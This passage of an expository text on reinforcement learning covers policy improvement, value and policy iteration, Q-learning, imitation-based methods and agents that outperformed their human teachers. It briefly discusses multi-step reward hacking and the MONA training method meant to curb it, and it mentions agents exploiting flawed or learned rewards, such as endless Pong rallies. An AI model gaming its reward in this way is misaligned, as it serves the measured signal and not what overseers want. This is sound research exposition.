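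This caution works for an agent that looks one step ahead. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that if the agent plans several steps ahead, a partial switch can make its policy worse even with exact values. In the running example, an agent that looks three steps ahead finds "right, on, jump". But if it follows that plan on only a tenth of its moves and the supervisor's policy on the rest, it earns about 3.8 from state 0, less than the supervisor, because after going right it usually fails to complete the plan. It has to follow the new plan on more than about 62 per cent of its moves to earn more than the supervisor.

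Kakade and Langford also proposed beginning training episodes in many different states, to reveal gains that don't show from the usual starting state. If the three states of the example are equally likely starting points, learning to jump raises the average value from about 2.3 to 5.3, so the improvement is easy to detect. Without such restarts, an agent may never reach the states where it could improve. In a 50-state chain they describe, where two actions lead backwards and one leads forwards, an agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal.

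### Imitation, one step and the full horizon

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent on all the rewards that follow an action. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training the agent only on the action's immediate reward and the supervisor's estimate of how much the action will help later. The aim is to keep agents from learning reward hacks that take several steps. In an appendix, the researchers work out how good such an agent can be.

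Suppose the supervisor's estimate is the discounted value of the next state under the supervisor's own policy. Adding the immediate reward to this estimate gives exactly Q(s, a), so the agent takes the action with the highest Q and the policy improvement theorem applies. By Theorem C.4 of the paper, the agent's policy is then worth at least as much as the supervisor's in every state. Farquhar and colleagues describe perfect imitation as a "0-step" improvement and their own method as one step. They expect ordinary reinforcement learning, which optimises over the full horizon, to earn more reward than either in most cases, but also to give the agent an incentive for multi-step reward hacking.

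| Training in the running example | V(0) | V(1) | V(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One step on the supervisor's values | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Full horizon | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The second row holds even if the supervisor doesn't know about the ten coins. The agent gets them as soon as it jumps, so it learns the jump's reward from the room, and the supervisor only has to estimate correctly that no further reward follows. If the coins arrived one step after the jump, the supervisor's estimate would have to include them. A supervisor who didn't know about the coins would leave them out, and the agent would stop, as the supervisor does.

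Theorem C.3, also in the appendix, assumes that the estimates are the values of the best possible policy. "Right" then scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the agent plays optimally throughout. Farquhar and colleagues call this an "existence proof". The theorem explains little about how an agent could overtake its supervisor, because anyone who had those values and could foresee the next state could follow the best policy, unless they lacked the time or physical skill.

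Planning one more step ahead can reduce an agent's reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in a task three steps long, where an agent that optimises one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that optimises two steps ahead takes another path and earns −91. Only planning over the full horizon is certain to do at least as well as planning over any shorter one.

### Measuring the values by letting the supervisor take over

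Few supervisors could write down a table of action values, but a trainer can measure them. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) does this with an algorithm called AggreVaTe, short for "aggregate values to imitate". The agent plays until a random moment and tries some action, then the supervisor takes over and plays to the end. The cost from that action onwards is one sample of the supervisor's Q. The agent trains on all the samples so far to choose low-cost actions, and the cycle repeats with the updated agent.

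AggreVaTe extends DAgger, in which the supervisor labels each state with the right action but doesn't indicate how bad the wrong ones are. Ross and Bagnell illustrate why this matters with a car near a cliff. Once the car goes over the edge, the expert would just hold the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate. A learner that counts only its disagreements with the expert may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

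With enough rounds of training, the agent's expected total cost J over T steps satisfies

J(agent) ≤ J(supervisor) + Tε

*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) gives a version of this bound in which ε measures the difference between the best policy the agent can represent and the supervisor's policy, using the supervisor's value function in the states the agent visits. If the agent can choose better actions than the supervisor in those states, ε is negative and the agent outperforms the supervisor. The paper therefore describes AggreVaTe as one approximate step of policy improvement from the supervisor's policy.

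The supervisor's values assume that the supervisor will take all the later actions, which can mislead a less skilful agent. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road between two cliffs and a long, safe road. The supervisor drives the short road without trouble, so the measured costs favour it. An agent that can't steer precisely enough will take the short road and eventually fall, although it could have driven the long one safely. The policy improvement theorem still holds, but its condition fails on the short road, where the agent can't produce an action as good as the supervisor's.

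An agent may also be better than its supervisor at continuing after an action. In the running example, the supervisor's values make "on" look bad in state 1 because the supervisor would stop in state 2, but "on" is worth 9 for an agent that has learned to jump. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) proves that valuing actions by how a suboptimal supervisor would continue can leave the agent with a policy that it could improve enormously by changing a single decision. The paper's algorithm, LOLS (locally optimal learning to search), randomly chooses after each trial action whether the supervisor or the agent plays to the end.

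This is enough to solve the example if the coin is fair and training episodes start in all three states. The agent first learns to jump. "On" then averages 4.95 (0.9 if the supervisor finishes, 9 if the agent does), which beats the 2 from "down". After that, "right" also averages 4.95 (1.8 or 8.1), which beats the 4 from "left".

In general the guarantee is weaker. Let β be the probability that the supervisor finishes, and let G be the total amount the agent could still gain by changing its decisions one at a time, each with the others held fixed. Chang and colleagues prove that

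β × (J(agent) − J(supervisor)) + (1 − β) × G ≤ Tδ

where δ is an average training error. G can't be negative. So if δ is small, either the agent does about as well as the supervisor and has little left to gain from single changes, or it has already beaten the supervisor by a wide margin. Reaching a policy that no single change would improve can take very long, however. They construct tasks in which the number of updates grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

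They tested the algorithm on dependency parsing, the task of working out the grammatical tree of a sentence. Three programs of different quality served as supervisors. The scores below are the percentage of words the trained agent attached to the correct parent word.

| Supervising program | Supervisor finishes | Coin toss | Agent finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
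| Arbitrary legal moves | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

With the coin toss, the agent did nearly as well under a supervisor that made arbitrary moves as under an optimal one, because the training sentences came with correct trees against which every attempt could be scored exactly. The agent surpassed its supervisor by learning from those scores.

Later methods use the two sources of values in sequence instead of mixing them. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts LOLS to language models this way. It trains on a guide's values for a set number of rounds, then switches to ordinary reinforcement learning. According to the paper, this removes a theoretical flaw caused by interleaving the two.

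### Several supervisors at once

In each state, an agent with several supervisors could follow the one whose policy has the highest value there. Hussing, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles*, call this a max-following policy. It is at least as good as the best supervisor's policy, because after each action the agent can switch to whichever supervisor is best in the new state, and switching this way never lowers the expected return. The policy improvement theorem holds for much the same reason.

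The gain can be very large. In one of their examples, three states lie in a row and each move between neighbouring states earns 1. One policy always goes right and the other always goes left, so each reaches an end and earns at most 2. The max-following policy turns round at the ends, so it earns 1 at every step, or 100 in a 100-step episode.

But it can also miss good combinations. One supervisor in the discussion of imitation plays "right, on, stop" and the other plays "left, down, jump". The second has the higher value in every state, so the agent copies that supervisor and earns 4 from state 0. A clone that copied the first supervisor in states 0 and 1 and the second in state 2 earned 8.1 without knowing any values, but only by luck, since nothing in its training favoured this division. In earlier work that Hussing and colleagues discuss, the agent looks one step ahead using the highest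 of the supervisors' values. Here it would choose "on" in state 1 but would still go left in state 0.

Small errors in the values can eliminate the extra gain, because two supervisors may look almost equally good in a state where only one leads to a good outcome. Hussing and colleagues prove that if the errors are small enough, the agent's performance still stays close to that of the best single supervisor. They tested a simplified version of their algorithm on a simulated robot arm, using pairs of policies trained for related tasks, such as putting a box in a bin and pushing a plate. The combined policy always did at least as well as the better of the two, and in some cases it completed a new task that neither could complete alone. They expect ordinary fine-tuning to outperform the combined policy if given much more training.

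### Where the supervisor's values would come from

All these results assume that the values of the supervisor's policy are known, at least approximately. Records of the supervisor's play can provide some of these values if the records include the rewards. A program can learn to predict the return from each state the supervisor visits, which gives V for those states. But the records contain no returns for actions the supervisor never takes, and those are the only actions that could improve the policy.

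Somebody therefore has to try the other actions, as in AggreVaTe, and that takes a human supervisor a lot of time. In the variant where a jump gives a reward of 12.5 with probability 4/5 and nothing otherwise, single results have a standard deviation of 5, so estimating the average with a standard error of 0.5 takes 100 jumps, and reducing the error to 0.25 takes 400. For longer tasks, the supervisor would have to keep playing after every trial. Comparing several actions fairly also means returning to the same state each time, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible elsewhere. *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement* (2018) calls this requirement of LOLS impractical.

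Asking the supervisor for a forecast takes less work. Farquhar and colleagues need such forecasts because they don't let approval depend on the observed consequences of the agent's action. If it did, the agent would again have an incentive for multi-step reward hacking. Their Theorem C.4 then holds only to the extent that the forecasts are right, and they acknowledge that even the most perceptive people have a limited ability to tell how good an action is. If forecasts of Q are off by up to half a point and the discount is 0.9, the general bound allows a loss of 10, which is more than the best policy earns from state 0 in the example.

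The theorem requires the supervisor to judge correctly how well things would go if they took an action once and then carried on exactly as they usually do. People may forecast their own results quite well in situations they know, but someone asked about an unfamiliar move may well imagine good play afterwards instead of their own. Suppose the supervisor has heard that experts get 8.1 by going right, and rates "right" at 8.1. For state 1, they think of their own habits and correctly rate "on" at 0.9 and "down" at 2. An agent that follows these ratings goes right and then down, earning 1.8, which is less than half of what the supervisor gets by going left.

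## Value iteration and what its convergence guarantee establishes

A single improvement step uses the values of the supervisor's policy, so how the supervisor would act later still influences every choice. Value iteration, which the notes *MDP algorithms* attribute to Richard Bellman (1957), repeats a one-step lookahead using the values from the previous round. This influence fades with each round, and the values approach those of the best policy.

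### The update and why it converges

The algorithm keeps an estimated value V(s) for every state. In one sweep it replaces every estimate with

new V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }

Here s′ is the state that follows action a, E is the average over chance outcomes, and V(s′) counts as zero if the episode has ended. This rule, the Bellman optimality update, scores each action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, then keeps the highest score. The estimates can start at any numbers and don't have to be the values of a real policy.

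The proof in *Reinforcement Learning* compares two sets of estimates, V and W, that differ by at most d in any state. An action's immediate reward is the same under both, so its two scores can differ only through the value of the next state. The expected value of the next state differs by at most d, because an average of differences can't exceed the largest of them, and discounting reduces this to γd. If the best action under V scores x, the same action scores at least x − γd under W, so the best score under W is at least x − γd. The same argument works with V and W swapped, so after one sweep the two sets of estimates differ by at most γd in any state.

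A standard result, the contraction mapping theorem, guarantees that a sweep of this kind leaves exactly one set of values unchanged. If W is that set, each sweep brings V closer to it:

largest error after k sweeps ≤ γᵏ × largest error at the start

Since γ is below 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero from any starting point. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this alone doesn't show that the limit is the value of the best policy.

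If value iteration starts from the exact values of any policy, the first sweep can't lower them, because the policy's own action is among those it compares. Later sweeps can't lower them either, because raising the estimates a sweep starts from never lowers the estimates it produces. The estimates therefore never fall as they approach the limit, so no policy is worth more than the limit. A policy that always takes the best-scoring action under the limiting values earns exactly those values, so it is the best policy. *CertRL* (2020) presents convergence proofs for value iteration that the proof-checking program Coq has verified.

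The supervisor does not appear in the value iteration update. The iteration can start from the supervisor's value estimates, but the values it converges to depend only on the rewards, the transition probabilities and the discount.

### The running example in full

The table shows the estimates, starting from the values of the supervisor's policy and ending when they stop changing. The last column is the general bound, 9 × 0.9ᵏ.

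| Sweep | Best-scoring actions | V(0) | V(1) | V(2) | Largest error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | left, down, jump | 4 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 8.1 |
| 2 | left, on, jump | 4 | 9 | 10 | 4.1 | 7.29 |
| 3 | right, on, jump | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 6.56 |

In the first sweep, "jump" scores 10 in state 2, against 1 for "stop". The value of state 1 doesn't reflect this yet, because the sweep still uses the old value of state 2. In the second sweep, "on" scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 in state 1 and replaces "down". In the third, "right" scores 8.1 in state 0, against 4 for "left", and the agent's return from state 0 exceeds the supervisor's for the first time. Somebody who tested the agent from state 0 after each of the first two sweeps would measure a return of 4 both times and might conclude that it had learned nothing.

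Starting from the supervisor's values doesn't reduce the number of sweeps here. If all three estimates start at 0, the first sweep also gives 4, 2 and 10, and the later sweeps are the same as before. If they all start at 100, the sweeps give (90, 90, 10), (81, 9, 10) and (8.1, 9, 10). Three sweeps are enough from any starting values, because no episode lasts longer than three steps.

Value iteration converges more slowly on tasks without an end. In the example of the machine that gives a reward of 1 or 0.8 at every step, depending on the button, suppose the supervisor this time always presses the worse one. At a discount of 0.9, their policy is worth 8 and the best policy is worth 10. Starting from 8, successive sweeps give 8.2, 8.38 and 8.542. Each sweep leaves exactly 0.9 times the previous error, so the general bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Reducing the error to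 a hundredth of its initial size takes 44 sweeps, or 459 at a discount of 0.99.

The agent can choose well long before its estimates are accurate. On this machine, it picks the better button after the first sweep. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites an older result by Dimitri Bertsekas that helps explain this. For most of the run, the estimates move up or down by nearly the same amount in every state. In a task that never ends, an equal error in every state adds the same amount to every action's score, so their ranking doesn't change.

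*Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025) argues that researchers still don't fully understand how fast the algorithm converges. It reports that errors keep shrinking by a constant factor even as the discount approaches 1, where the standard bound suggests much slower progress.

### Policy iteration

The operations researcher Ronald Howard (2002) recalls applying value iteration to the catalogue mailings of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, an early commercial use of the method. The model had about 50 states, with one transition per season, and the reward was the profit from a customer's purchases minus the cost of the catalogues. The transition probabilities came from the company's mailing records.

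The best policy differed from the one Sears was using and gave up some immediate profit for the sake of customers' later purchases. The model predicted a gain of a few per cent, or several million dollars a year. Howard recalls that the results closely matched this prediction, first in a test group and then across all customers. He thought the data were buried in company archives, so outsiders can't check his account. If it is accurate, the algorithm used measurements of customers' behaviour to find a better policy than the one Sears was using, without anyone at Sears having to know a better one beforehand.

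The project made Howard suspect that one could find the best policy more directly. He described a method for doing so, policy iteration, in a chapter of his book (Howard, 1960). The method repeats the single improvement step, computing the exact values of each new policy (policy evaluation) before improving it.

In the running example, policy iteration passes through the same rows as value iteration. On the machine with two buttons, it is much faster. It switches to the better button in the first round, and the next evaluation gives exactly 10, which value iteration approaches but never reaches.

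Policy iteration also stops after finitely many rounds. Each round raises the value of at least one state until no action can improve on the current policy, so the algorithm never returns to an earlier policy, and a finite task has finitely many policies. With n states and two actions in each, there are 2ⁿ policies. *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) proves that the number the algorithm considers is at most proportional to 2ⁿ/n. That bound is still enormous for large n, but *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that in practice policy iteration tends to need far fewer rounds than value iteration.

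However, a round of policy iteration takes more computation than a sweep of value iteration. By the operation counts in *Reinforcement Learning*, a task with 1,000 states and 10 actions takes about a billion operations per round, compared with about ten million per sweep. Modified policy iteration is a compromise that evaluates each policy only roughly before improving it.

### Policies along the way

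An agent may have to act before its value estimates have converged. The natural choice is the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value. If value iteration starts from the exact values of the supervisor's policy, the greedy policy at every iteration performs at least as well as the supervisor's in every state.

When value iteration starts from the supervisor's values, no sweep lowers an estimate, so the estimates stay at or above those values. The argument that proves the policy improvement theorem then shows that the greedy policy is worth at least the current estimates, and therefore at least as much as the supervisor's policy. *Variance Reduced Value Iteration and Faster Algorithms for Solving Markov Decision Processes* (2017) also maintains estimates that a sweep would not lower, to avoid a loss when it turns them into a policy.

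Other starting estimates don't give this protection. Suppose the supervisor overestimates the value of state 1 and the estimates start at (4, 5, 1). "Right" then scores 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and beats "left", but the greedy action in state 1 is still "down". The agent goes right, then down, and earns 1.8 instead of 4. The first sweep changes the estimates to (4.5, 2, 10), and the greedy action in state 0 is "left" again. No policy in the example is worth 4.5 from state 0. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* makes the more general observation that value iteration can pass through sets of values that belong to no policy, whereas policy iteration always works with the values of an actual policy.

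There is also a limit on how bad a greedy policy can be from any start. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, consider estimates that are within e of the optimal values. Their limit on the loss L in any state has the same form as the bound for a single improvement step, but the comparison is with the best policy instead of the supervisor's:

L ≤ 2γe/(1 − γ)

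In the running example, e is at most 9 × 0.9ᵏ after k sweeps, and the greedy policy's loss is at most 18 times that. These bounds guarantee that the agent beats the supervisor from state 0 once the bound on the loss falls below 4.1, which takes 35 sweeps. The greedy policy is already the best one after two sweeps.

The bound depends on e, which nobody can calculate without the optimal values. Singh and Yee therefore add a second bound that the agent can compute. If the largest change in a sweep is δ, the estimates before that sweep were within δ/(1 − γ) of the optimal values. A fourth sweep in the running example changes nothing, so δ is 0 and the agent has the optimal values. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (2026) develops stopping rules for control systems. If every update is exact, these rules keep the final values within a chosen distance of the optimal values.

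An agent can fail at its task and still lose little discounted return. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away. At a discount of 0.9, the best policy is worth about 0.005 at the start, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses only about 0.005. Singh and Yee warn designers to choose rewards and discounts with such cases in mind.

### Learning without a model

A sweep requires knowing the reward and the possible next states for every action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both value iteration and policy iteration as methods that need a known model of this kind. If the supervisor writes the model, it may contain the supervisor's mistakes. For example, a supervisor who believes that jumping earns nothing will enter a reward of 0 for it. The sweeps then start at (4, 2, 1) and stay there, because the supervisor's policy is optimal in that model.

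Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, uses experience instead of a model. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it moves that one estimate part of the way towards what it observed:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max over b of Q(s′, b)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves. The agent jumps and learns that jumping earns 10, even if its supervisor was sure that it earns nothing.

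Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning's estimates converge to the optimal action values with probability 1 if the task is a finite Markov decision process with bounded rewards, and the agent stores its estimates in a table and tries every action in every state infinitely often. For each state and action, the learning rates must also add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.

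Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the last condition. Their sum is infinite, so an estimate can recover from any starting value, and the sum of their squares is finite, so chance variation averages out. In the variant where a jump gives 12.5 with probability 4/5 and nothing otherwise, these rates average the results, and the estimate settles at 10. With a constant rate of 0.5, the estimate never settles. From 10, a failed jump lowers it to 5 and a successful one raises it to 11.25.

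*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) notes that the condition on the rates already implies infinitely many visits, since a finite number of rates between 0 and 1 can't add up to infinity. Watkins and Dayan concede that this is a strong requirement, but add that no method could guarantee finding the best policy under a weaker one, because these tasks involve chance.

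The agent could learn from records of somebody else's play instead of choosing its own actions, provided the records included the rewards and covered every action. In the running example, the supervisor's records are missing three actions that the supervisor never tried. If all estimates start at 0, theirs never change, and the greedy policy is the supervisor's policy.

An agent usually explores by taking a random action with a small probability ε and the action that looks best otherwise. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) explains when this leads the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. The agent must be able to reach every state from its starting state, and no group of states may trap it forever. A robot that falls into a pit and can't climb out gets no more practice outside the pit unless someone lifts it out.

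Exploration that eventually covers everything may still take a long time. Suppose an agent still prefers the supervisor's actions but picks at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of its random picks match the supervisor's action, so it departs from the supervisor on 5 per cent of its moves. Starting from state 0, it completes "right, on, jump" in about one episode out of 8,000. Watkins and Dayan's theorem guarantees convergence in the limit, but not within any particular time. It also requires the agent to keep trying every action, including those a supervisor would forbid as dangerous.

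### Neural networks instead of tables

A chess program can't keep a separate number for every position, so it uses a function approximator, usually a neural network, whose weights determine the values of all positions. Training one position's value then changes others, and the convergence proof no longer applies. Watkins found that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when its values aren't stored in a table.

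A task with two states shows how this can happen. State A always leads to state B, B leads back to itself, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The approximator has one weight w and gives A the value w and B the value 2w, so it can represent the true values exactly with w = 0. Suppose w starts at 1 and the discount is 0.9. The values are then 1 and 2, and the largest error is 2. The Bellman update gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for both states, so the largest error falls to 1.8, as the theorem guarantees. But the approximator can't give both states the same value unless that value is 0. The least-squares fit is w = 1.08, which gives A 1.08 and B 2.16. The largest error has grown from 2 to 2.16, and it grows by 8 per cent in every later sweep.

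The update reduces the largest error, but fitting the new values can increase it by more. More data wouldn't help, because the example already uses the exact update in every state.

Policy iteration has similar problems. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) reviews cases in which approximation made learning diverge, swing between poor policies or settle on a bad one, sometimes the worst available. Errors in evaluating a policy can corrupt the next improvement even with a known model or unlimited data. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues also question whether more accurate values necessarily lead to a better policy, an assumption they call plausible but far from self-evident.

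Policy gradient methods estimate how the expected return would change if each action became slightly more likely, then adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the return. They can stop at a policy that no small change improves. Suppose the agent in the running example adjusts its action probabilities directly, always starts in state 0, and departs from the supervisor's action 5 per cent of the time in each state. Going right then earns about 1.77 on average, against 4 for going left, so with small steps the method reduces the probability of "right" to zero. The agent no longer reaches states 1 and 2, so it can't learn to jump, and it earns 4, like the supervisor. If episodes started in all three states, it would learn to jump, then to play "on", and finally to go right.

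Researchers have proved stronger results for policy gradients, but only under assumptions about the approximator. According to Eshwar and colleagues, some proofs assume that the approximator can represent the action values of every policy, while others assume that its errors stay below a fixed limit throughout training. The guarantees typically cover the average or smallest shortfall during training, and they weaken as the errors grow. If the errors are large, the guarantees don't rule out oscillation or a poor final policy.

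Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration moves only a small way towards the greedy policy at each step, and each step is guaranteed to improve the policy. Two widely used algorithms, TRPO (trust region policy optimization) and PPO (proximal policy optimization), follow the same idea by limiting how far each update may change the policy. Eshwar and colleagues point out that the theory behind them relies on accurate values for essentially every state and action, which a neural network doesn't provide.

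Eshwar and colleagues propose a fix called Reliable Policy Iteration. When it evaluates a policy, it accepts new value estimates only if they meet two conditions. None can be lower than before, and recomputing them by looking one step ahead under that policy must not lower any of them. The second condition is the one that protected value iteration when it started from the supervisor's values. Among the sets of estimates that qualify, the algorithm picks the one farthest from the old set. Eshwar and colleagues prove that, with any approximator, the estimates never fall and each policy's true values are at least as high as its estimates.

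If the method starts from a cautious estimate of the supervisor's action values that meets the condition, no later policy can be worth less than that estimate. The agent may still do worse than the supervisor. For example, if the estimate for state 0 is 3 and the supervisor earns 4 there, the proof allows a policy worth 3. The final policy is guaranteed to be optimal only if the values are stored in a table.

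In a stock-keeping task with a known model, the method learned faster than approximate versions of the older algorithms and ended with better policies. In a task with rare rewards, the conservative version learned more cautiously but often found better final policies. In simulated robot tasks, both versions matched or beat standard methods. The estimated returns in the robot tasks were often but not always below the actual returns, so the guarantee holds only approximately with large networks.

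### Changing environments and faulty rewards

The proof assumes that every sweep applies the same update, so the rewards and transition probabilities must stay fixed. If they change slowly, the agent's estimates can still stay close to the optimal values. Suppose the optimal values change by at most m between sweeps. Each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ, and the change adds at most m, so in the long run the error is at most m/(1 − γ). With a discount of 0.9 and a change of at most 0.1 per sweep, the estimates eventually stay within about 1 of the optimal values.

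An opponent who learns can cause larger changes. Once the opponent finds a weakness in the agent's play, moves that used to win may lose, and the agent's old experience misleads it. *Reinforcement Learning* remarks that researchers often apply algorithms designed for a single agent to games such as chess and poker. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this use when the opponents also learn, although the algorithms may still work well.

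The theorem also holds for any bounded reward, whether or not it measures what the supervisor wants. With the faulty counter, the sweeps would run exactly as in the table, and the agent would still learn to jump.

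## Agents that passed their human teachers during training

The convergence theorem for Q-learning does not cover neural networks or opponents that learn, so in those cases only experiments can show whether an agent surpasses the people it learned from. The board game Go is unusually well suited to such experiments because researchers can train a network on human games, then reward it for winning, and play the later version against the earlier one.

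### From human games to self-play

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained AlphaGo's policy network to imitate human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. The trained network predicted the human player's move in 57 per cent of new positions. They then made a copy and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The copy's reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end of the game. Policy gradient updates made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely.

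After this training, the copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the clone. According to the paper, a winning rate of 79 per cent corresponds to roughly one amateur rank on the server, so rewarding wins raised the policy a little more than one rank above the clone. Without looking ahead, the copy also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 continuations for every move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi.

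The 80 per cent result was against a clone, which may play worse than the people it copies because its errors compound, or better because it averages out their mistakes. The full AlphaGo program, which added a network for evaluating positions and a search through possible continuations, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none.

AlphaGo's reinforcement-learning network started as a copy of a network trained to imitate human experts, and became the stronger player. But AlphaGo played better when the imitation network suggested moves for its search. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The reinforcement-learning network's games were better for training AlphaGo to judge positions.

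AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a network that starts by playing randomly. At each move, a search guided by the network simulates 1,600 continuations and usually finds a stronger move than the network would choose alone. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices more closely and predict the winner more accurately. The search then uses the improved network, and the cycle repeats. The paper describes this as a form of policy iteration, in which the search improves the policy and the game results evaluate it.

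The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. They tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. The self-taught network remained the worse imitator, and even a larger version trained for 40 days predicted only 51.3 per cent of the professionals' moves. It was better at predicting who would win their games. (One sentence in the paper says the opposite, but the paper's own table gives the figures above.)

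Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that professionals had not known. After 72 hours of training, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles, by 100 games to none. Changes in design account for part of that result. The match against AlphaGo Master is a fairer test of the human data, because Master used the same algorithm and architecture but added human games and hand-made features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero won that match by 89 games to 11.

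Much of this strength came from searching ahead during play. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with the search but 3,055 using the network alone, slightly below the 3,144 of the program that beat Fan Hui. The size of its lead over human players therefore depends on whether "the agent's policy" means the move the network picks immediately or the move it picks after a search.

### Behaviour that people could recognise but not demonstrate

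Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, studied what an agent can learn when a person has to supply the goal, unlike in Go, where the rules determine the winner. The person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward function from these choices, using the same formula that T-REX later applied to ranked demonstrations. The agent trains on the learned reward while the person continues to compare new clips.

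In this way a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time. They had no reward function for a backflip and saw no clear way to write one. To demonstrate one, they would have had to control the joints of a body very unlike a human's. The agent thus passed its supervisors' ability, although nobody measured how well a person could have done with the same controls.

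On tasks that had a score, the researchers hid it from the agent and used it only to measure the result. With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. In the racing game Enduro, the agents beat a standard algorithm that trained on the true score. An agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely learns anything from the score, but people also favoured clips in which the agent was only getting closer to passing one. But in Q\*bert, the agent never got beyond the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

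The supervisors in these experiments judged what they saw happen, which is easier than forecasting it. In the running example, a supervisor who prefers a clip of the jump to a clip of stopping doesn't have to foresee that "right" leads to the jump. The learning algorithm works that out by adding up the predicted rewards along the route. If the learned reward is 4 for "left" and 0 for "right" and "on", the agent takes the long route if the learned reward for the jump is above about 4.9.

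The learned reward was reliable only for behaviour similar to what people had judged. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents in the game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. If the researchers had kept collecting comparisons during training, people would have seen these rallies and could have rated them lower.

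### An imperfect supervisor and a reward together

An agent can also learn from a supervisor's example and a reward at the same time. In *TGRL* ("teacher guided reinforcement learning"), Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained agents to maximise the task's reward minus a penalty for disagreeing with a supervisor. To set the size of the penalty, they trained a second policy on the reward alone. The penalty grew when the main policy did better than the second one and shrank when it did worse.

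The supervisors were programs, so the researchers could choose how skilled each supervisor was. The figures below are success rates after training, averaged over ten runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Supervisor's success rate | Agent's success rate, Tiger Door | Agent's success rate, Lava Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 97% ± 0.8 |
| 40% | 100% | 65% ± 8.1 |

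Tiger Door is a maze in which a goal and a trap swap places at random. The supervisor can see which is which, but the agent can't until it touches a button. An agent that only imitates never learns to touch the button, because the supervisor doesn't need to. Even with a perfect supervisor, it has to guess at the last fork and reaches the goal only half the time. An agent that learns from reward has a reason to make the detour to the button.

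In Lava Crossing, an agent that learned from both the reward and the weakest supervisor succeeded 65 per cent of the time. That supervisor succeeded 40 per cent of the time, and a standard algorithm trained on the reward alone never succeeded. The supervisor's actions led the agent to rewards it would not have found alone, and the rewards then let it improve on those actions.

In a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, the agent quickly matched an imperfect supervisor, then kept improving from the reward until it passed the supervisor. In a harder version of the task, where the agent had only touch sensors, it did not pass a better-informed supervisor. The supervisor succeeded 78 per cent of the time and the agent 73 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for an agent that learned only by imitation and 47 per cent for one that learned only from the reward.

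The running example shows why the size of the penalty matters. Suppose the agent receives a fixed penalty c each time it departs from the supervisor's action. In state 2, jumping is better than stopping if c is below 9. The long route from state 0 departs from the supervisor three times, so its discounted return falls to 8.1 − 2.71c, which exceeds the 4 from "left" only if c is below about 1.5. With a penalty of 3, the agent would learn to jump in state 2 but would still go left from state 0.

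Shenfeld and colleagues note a related problem that an adjustable penalty may not solve. If the better policy is very different from the supervisor's, the policies in between may be worse than the supervisor's, and the agent may keep imitating the supervisor. The policy gradient agent in the running example never learned to go right for the same reason.

### Language models trained on checked answers

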